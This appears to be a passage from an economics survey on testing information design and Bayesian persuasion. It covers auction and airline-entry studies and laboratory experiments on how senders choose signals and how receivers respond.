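Suppose the two bids are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 50. The average winning bid is then 33.3, and the lease is worth between 33.3 and 66.7 on average.

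An analyst who assumes what each company knows can calculate a single figure for the companies' profit. Suppose the lease is worth the sum of two independent amounts and each company knows one of them. Each company's best bid then equals the amount it knows, so the amounts, like the bids, are spread evenly between 0 and 50 and the average lease is worth 50. The companies' combined profit is 16.7 per lease. Without the assumption about information, it could be anywhere from zero to 33.3.

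This calculation uses only two of the ways in which a company could have changed its bids. Syrgkanis, Tamer and Ziani (2017), in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, use every possible change, so their method gives the narrowest range that the bids allow. In one example, an earlier bound by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris is twice as wide, because it considers only changes to higher bids and ignores the observed bids. The paper applies the method to auctions of exploratory oil leases off the US coast.

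An analyst can pool hundreds of auctions without first sorting them by what the bidders knew or which equilibrium they played. If two collections of auctions each satisfy the obedience constraints, their combined record does too, because the constraints are linear inequalities, which still hold when added together. The same method gives the best and worst revenue that a seller could expect from a new auction format.

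### Voters who choose a distant party

Gualdani and Sinha (2019), in *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, apply the one-person version to the 2017 UK general election. They use a spatial model, in which voters prefer parties with positions close to their own, and make only weak assumptions about what voters know.

Suppose 10% of a group of voters are closer to party B than to party A. If they all care only about policy and know both parties' positions, exactly 10% vote for B. If 15% do, some voters may like B for other reasons, such as its leader, or voters may be poorly informed. An analyst who assumes full knowledge would conclude the former. But a voter who cares only about policy chooses B when she thinks it is at least as likely as A to be closer to her, so as many as 20% could vote for B, by the limit p/t with p = 10% and t = 50%. If the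 voters' prior is correct on average, only a share above 20% would show that some of them care about something else. Gualdani and Sinha find that an analyst's conclusions about voters' preferences in the election data can depend on what the analyst assumes about their information.

### Do hub airlines know more than their rivals?

An analyst can also use obedience constraints to test claims about what players know. Each player must be willing to follow her recommendation given everything she knows, so giving players more information adds constraints and rules out outcomes. In the supermarket example, a chain that knows demand never opens in a weak town, so the two chains open together in at most half of all towns. If the analyst knows the payoffs and sees both chains in 60% of towns, she can conclude that neither chain always knows demand.

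Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2026), in *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, turn this into a statistical test and apply it to US airlines. They ask whether an airline with a hub at one end of a route, which has lower costs and attracts more passengers, also knows more about its competitors' profits. Their data cover 1,810 routes in the first quarter of 2019, each with a hub at one end or both. They group the airlines on each route into three players: the hub airline, other major airlines, and low-cost and smaller carriers. The hub airlines served 42.5% of the routes, the other majors 15.2% and the third group 79.8%.

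Han and colleagues sorted the routes into 16 types by population and by the size of each player's presence at the airports. For each type, they tested the hypothesis that the hub airline knew at least everything that affected all three players' profits, and that the others knew at least what affected their own. After a correction for running many tests at once, they rejected it for seven of the 16 types, six of which were among the eight types with large populations. They conclude that hub airlines probably know less about their rivals than this hypothesis requires.

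A rejection could also mean that the hub airline knows more than the other airlines about some things and less about others. The result depends on the payoff model too. Han and colleagues treat each route as a separate market, although airlines plan networks, and combine several carriers into one player. If these simplifications distort the payoffs, the observed entry decisions could fall outside the permitted set even if hub airlines know everything.

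The nine types that passed are weak evidence that hub airlines are better informed, because they would also pass if every airline knew everything. In simulations, Han and colleagues found that the test could not detect small gaps in what firms knew, because slightly imperfect information produces outcomes that better information could also have produced.

### Free payoffs explain everything

These tests need some knowledge of payoffs. For the first judge, the table shows how far an analyst would have to adjust either the prior or the judge's tolerance for risk to explain each release rate.

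| Release rate | Highest prior risk, if she tolerates a risk of 0.4 | Lowest tolerance, if the prior risk is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 83% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A judge who releases 90% of defendants contradicts a prior of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.4, but a small change to either removes the conflict. An analyst who may choose both can set them equal, so that the judge is indifferent before learning anything and any release rate is optimal. Doval and colleagues point out that, for any set of choices, some prior and payoffs make a person indifferent between all the actions she takes. Likewise, in games, payoffs that make every player indifferent are compatible with any outcome.

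The common prior therefore restricts choices only when payoffs are also restricted. The choices of two judges who draw cases from the same pool can contradict a shared prior, as Carla's and Ana's did in the first section, but only if the observer knows something about the risks each judge will tolerate. Empirical researchers usually assume that payoffs follow a simple formula, such as one in which profit depends on population and the number of competitors in the same way in every town. Doval and colleagues need a formula for payoffs but not for the prior, because their inequalities then give every prior that fits the observed choices.

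Even when payoffs are known, a rejection may only mean that the players share a mistaken prior, like the forecasters who overrated their sources. If both supermarket chains believed that 80% of towns had strong demand, each would expect to gain 0.2 by opening alongside the other, so both would open in every town.

Predictions also become less precise when the analyst allows players to have any information. Han and colleagues warn that predictions about a change in policy may be too wide to be useful, and suggest using tests like theirs to justify assuming that players start with more information. If an analyst could show that one chain knows demand, the highest possible share of towns with both chains would fall from 67% to 50%.

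The range also covers every equilibrium the players might choose, which matters to anyone who wants to bring about a particular outcome. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that recommendations can reproduce an outcome of a richer information structure while also allowing worse equilibria that the original information would have prevented. This is not a problem for an observer who asks only whether some information could explain the data. But a regulator who plans to send the recommendations can rely on them in every game only if she assumes that the players will choose the equilibrium she prefers.

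## Persuasion experiments with a prior set by the experimenter

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the subjects' priors, payoffs and information, which an observer of court or market records has to guess. Suppose she tells everyone that an urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and a computer then draws a ball. The prior probability of red is 1/3, which matches how often red is drawn on average, and everyone has heard the same announcement. A subject who acts against the theory has probably made a mistake in updating, misjudged the other players, or wanted something other than the money.

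The payments can also keep risk aversion from affecting the receiver's choice. A receiver who earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly and nothing otherwise should name the more likely colour however much she dislikes risk, because only her chance of winning matters. Her threshold is therefore 1/2. The experimenter usually sets the sender's payoff too, and Mensch notes that little experimental work departs from this practice.

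### Cards in envelopes

Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, ran one of the first tests of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, with 144 undergraduates. A sender puts two red cards and three blue cards into red or blue envelopes, one card in each. The computer picks one envelope. The receiver sees its colour, knows how the sender filled the envelopes, and guesses the colour of the card inside. She earns one unit for a correct guess, and the sender earns one unit if she guesses red.

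The prior probability of a red card is 0.4, so receivers should guess red at most 0.4/0.5 = 80% of the time. A sender reaches this limit by putting both red cards and two blue ones into red envelopes, but only if receivers always guess red after seeing a red envelope, when the two colours are equally likely. Lu (2017), in *Discussion of “Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory”*, reports that receivers in this position guessed red about 60% of the time, which would give the sender 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Moving one blue card to a blue envelope raises the posterior probability of red after a red envelope to 2/3, and the sender then wins 60% of the time. Nguyen therefore treats this safer signal as optimal.

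In pilot sessions, senders seemed to choose at random. For the main sessions, with 84 subjects and 80 paid rounds, Nguyen cut the sender's options to four and showed senders the average past payoff of each. Receivers guessed as the theory predicts in 91% of rounds. Senders chose the optimal signal about a third of the time at first, not much more than chance, and about 70% of the time by the end.

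The average combines senders who behaved differently. According to Lu, about half settled on the optimal signal, a quarter settled on another and a quarter never settled. Lu wondered whether some of those who settled on another signal had been unlucky when they tried the optimal one, so that its average payoff looked poor.

### Senders who can change their message

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied how far senders could commit. The urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and again the sender wants the receiver to guess red. The sender announces a rule that gives the chance of each message for each colour of ball. With some probability the rule binds. Otherwise the sender sees the ball and can secretly choose a different message. The receiver sees the announced rule and the message, then guesses the colour. The 384 students each played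 25 rounds in one of six versions of the game, and the analysis uses the last ten.

In three versions, senders could say anything. An unbound sender should then always say "red", and receivers should ignore her, so a binding rule should make messages more informative. In the other three, senders could only tell the truth or stay silent. Receivers should then treat silence as a sign of blue, so an unbound sender should reveal every red ball. A binding rule lets her stay silent on all the red balls and half of the blue ones, so it should make messages less informative.

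If the rule always binds, receivers in both cases should guess red for every red ball and half of the blue ones, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between ball and guess. The table shows the correlation a Bayesian receiver would have achieved with the messages senders used.

| Chance that the rule binds | Any message: predicted | Any message: observed | Truth or silence: predicted | Truth or silence: observed |
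|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment changed the results in the predicted direction in both cases, but by less than predicted, especially when senders could only tell the truth or stay silent. The prediction fails most in the last row, where the two observed figures should be equal. Receivers' mistakes cannot be the direct cause, because the calculation replaces the actual receivers with a Bayesian one.

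Fréchette and colleagues' explanation is what they call commitment blindness, meaning that some senders choose their rule as if it would never bind them. Such senders always say "red" if they can say anything, and reveal everything if they are limited to truth or silence. In the working-paper version, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) group the strategies from the games with an 80% chance of binding. About 30% of strategies were commitment-blind when senders could say anything, and 33% when they were limited to truth or silence. Another 46% and 23%, respectively, were close to the theory. A typical sender stayed in the same group more than 80% of the time, so the average of 0.32 combines people who persuade roughly as predicted with people whose messages convey no information.

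The working paper also reports a test of a higher threshold with 72 subjects. Receivers earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so they should have guessed red only when its probability was at least 3/4. This lowers the largest share of red guesses the sender can induce from 2/3 to 4/9, and the sender should tell the truth about five blue balls in six instead of one in two. About 40% of strategies were close to this optimum. Another 26% would have been nearly optimal at the old threshold but were not informative enough to persuade a Bayesian at the new one.

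### Where receivers draw the line

To study receivers more closely, Fréchette and colleagues ran a simpler version with 70 subjects, in which the sender had two messages and the rule was always binding. Receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the evidence made red at least as likely as blue, and 11% of the time when it did not. Apart from ties, a Bayesian would always have guessed red in the first case and never in the second.

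Most receivers were more consistent than these averages suggest. For 46%, a fixed threshold explained every guess, and for 89% it explained more than 80% of guesses. But the thresholds differed, and only a quarter were within five percentage points of the threshold that a Bayesian's guesses would have shown. Some receivers needed much stronger evidence than a Bayesian would, and others needed less. The average response rises smoothly with the evidence because it combines many receivers who switch their guesses at different thresholds.

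A sender who faces such receivers should provide more evidence than the theory recommends, since a belief of exactly 1/2 persuades only some of them. Fréchette and colleagues estimated that, when senders were always bound by their rule, the best reply to the actual receivers would have produced a correlation of 0.60 if senders could say anything and 0.75 if they could only tell the truth or stay silent. Senders who could only tell the truth or stay silent came close, at 0.77, but those who could say anything revealed much less than they should have for their own benefit.

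*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which a researcher can use private information to choose a favourable sample and win an evaluator's approval. Researchers behaved as predicted, but the receivers, here the evaluators, again deviated significantly from the theory.

### Resentment, payment and competition

A receiver may understand the evidence and still refuse to be persuaded. Under the optimal signal, she gains nothing from the evidence, and when she is indifferent she can punish the sender by guessing blue without lowering her own expected payoff. Lu mentions that some of Nguyen's receivers may have punished senders who chose less informative signals. Au and Li (2018) built such reciprocity into the persuasion model and tested it. According to Fréchette and colleagues, senders in that experiment chose the receiver's posteriors directly, so receivers did not have to apply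 Bayes' rule. The results still conflicted with the standard theory in some respects, which errors in updating cannot easily explain.

Someone who wants another person to act can persuade them or pay them, and in theory the two methods work in parallel. *Incentives or Persuasion?* (Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, 2019) compared the two and found that senders did better by persuading than by paying, and that receivers were more demanding when offered money. Senders' strategies were close to the optimum on average, though Fréchette and colleagues point out that the simple design built part of the predicted behaviour into the task.

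Wu and Ye (2023), whose experiment Mensch also lists among the direct tests, added a second sender. Receivers used information from both senders and earned more than with one, but competition did not lead senders to reveal everything.

### Advice to two people at once

With several receivers, each must also predict what the others will do. Ziegler (2023), in *Persuading an audience*, tested whether public or private advice works better in this case. Two workers each decide whether to work on a project that is equally likely to be easy or difficult. A worker who stays out gets 170 points. In one version, the workers benefit from each other's company:

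| | Other also works | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Easy project | 210 | 180 |
| Difficult project | 100 | 70 |

A computer always recommends work on an easy project and sometimes recommends it on a difficult one. Public advice goes to both workers, so a worker who follows it gains 40 on an easy project and loses 70 on a difficult one. She should therefore follow it if the computer recommends work on at most 40/70, or 57%, of difficult projects. With private advice, the computer sends only one worker at a time to a difficult project, where she loses 100, so each worker can get this bad advice on at most 40% of difficult projects. Public advice can therefore produce more work. In the other version, workers get in each other's way, and each loses 150 when they work together on a difficult project. The limit for public advice then falls to 27%, below the 40% for private advice.

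Ziegler set the advice somewhat below these limits, well below them or above them in an experiment with 432 participants. In the first two cases, following the advice was the best response, and participants followed it 78% and 90% of the time. When the advice exceeded the limits, they followed it 66% of the time, more than the theory predicts. The experiment directly tested the obedience constraints, which predicted fairly well where people would follow advice and where they would follow it less.

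The predictions were less accurate about the difference between public and private advice. When one worker's effort made the other's more worthwhile, public advice raised the share who worked by 9 percentage points more than private advice, compared with a predicted 3. When it made the other's less worthwhile, private advice was predicted to do better by 4 points, but there was no clear difference. Participants were generally more willing to follow public advice. Ziegler gives two reasons. Private advice leaves people unsure what the other worker was told, which makes behaviour noisier. It also misleads one worker alone, and workers who had this experience worked less afterwards, while those who were misled together did not.

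In a second experiment with 360 participants, people took the role of the sender. They chose public advice 55% of the time, and more often when workers benefited from having others join them, as the theory predicts. The median sender chose the most aggressive advice that a risk-neutral worker should still follow, but senders underestimated how much aggressive advice put workers off.

### The same evidence, opposite conclusions

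People's beliefs can diverge after they see the same evidence, even when the experimenter sets the prior. Suppose Ana and Ben are judging the colour of the second of two balls, each equally likely to be red or blue. Ana has a private clue that the first ball is red, and Ben has one that it is blue. Both still give the second ball an even chance of being red. If the experimenter then announces that the two balls match, Ana thinks the second ball is probably red, and Ben thinks it is probably blue. Their disagreement is consistent with a common prior, but they should agree if they learn each other's clues.

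Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) tested this idea in *Diverging Opinions*, where subjects formed an opinion on one question from two-dimensional information. Their opinions diverged, and they still disagreed after they had enough information to agree. Subjects gave too little weight to evidence they had to infer from other people's choices, but not to evidence they saw directly. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that people are too sceptical of other people's decisions. In theory, exchanging posteriors leads to agreement, but this depends on each person trusting that the other has reasoned correctly.

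### Is an announced prior a shared prior?

Reading the instructions aloud, as Fréchette and colleagues did, makes it common knowledge that the experimenter announced a prior. It doesn't guarantee that subjects believe the announcement, or that they expect others to use it.

Suppose a receiver suspects that the computer draws red only a quarter of the time, although the experimenter says a third. Her prior odds of red are 1/3 instead of 1/2, so she will guess red only after evidence that is at least three times as likely under red as under blue. That evidence would raise the probability of red to 0.6 for someone with the announced prior, so an analyst who assumes she believes the announcement will conclude that her threshold is 0.6. Fréchette and colleagues may therefore have estimated different thresholds because receivers had different priors, just as Carla's purchases could come from optimism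 or a low threshold. By Alonso and Câmara's argument, a sender who expected such doubts would also offer stronger evidence, even if the sender believed the announcement.

Doubt about the prior cannot explain all of the receivers' behaviour. Fréchette and colleagues found that some receivers sometimes guessed blue even when the evidence for red was conclusive, which only a prior that rules out red could justify. Receivers also responded to the colour of the message. When the evidence made red at least as likely as blue, they guessed red 62% of the time after a red message but only 38% after a blue one. Part of this gap may arise because red messages carried stronger evidence, but Fréchette and colleagues regard the gap as inconsistent with Bayesian behaviour.

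Asking people for their beliefs helps, but it doesn't settle whether they start from the wrong prior or underreact to advice. After a recommendation to work, Ziegler's participants underestimated the chance that a project was easy by about 8 percentage points. If public advice recommends work on every easy project and 48% of difficult ones, the correct posterior after that recommendation is 68%. Someone who reports 60% may be giving the advice too little weight, or may be updating correctly from a prior of 42% instead of the announced 50%. Varying the advice can distinguish the two explanations, because a wrong prior shifts the reported log-odds away from the correct value by the same amount whatever the advice, while underreaction shifts them more when the advice is more informative.

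Ziegler could separate beliefs from preferences more cleanly. Participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery. The lottery had the payoffs and probabilities they would have faced if both they and the other worker had followed the advice. The experimenter stated the odds, so participants didn't have to update their beliefs or predict anyone else's behaviour. At the most generous odds, 86% took the lottery. The share was 42 percentage points lower when the lottery's expected value was just above the safe payment. Risk aversion therefore explains much of the reluctance to follow aggressive advice. It could affect choices with these payoffs, whereas a prize of $2 or nothing rules it out.

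Ziegler also asked participants what they expected other workers to do. They predicted responses to public and private advice about equally well, but overestimated how many others would follow a recommendation to work, by 9 points when workers benefited from others working too and by 14 points when the advice was too aggressive to be worth trusting. Most participants' choices were close to the best available given their beliefs about the project and each other. But they misjudged one another even though everyone had heard the same prior and the same rule for the advice.
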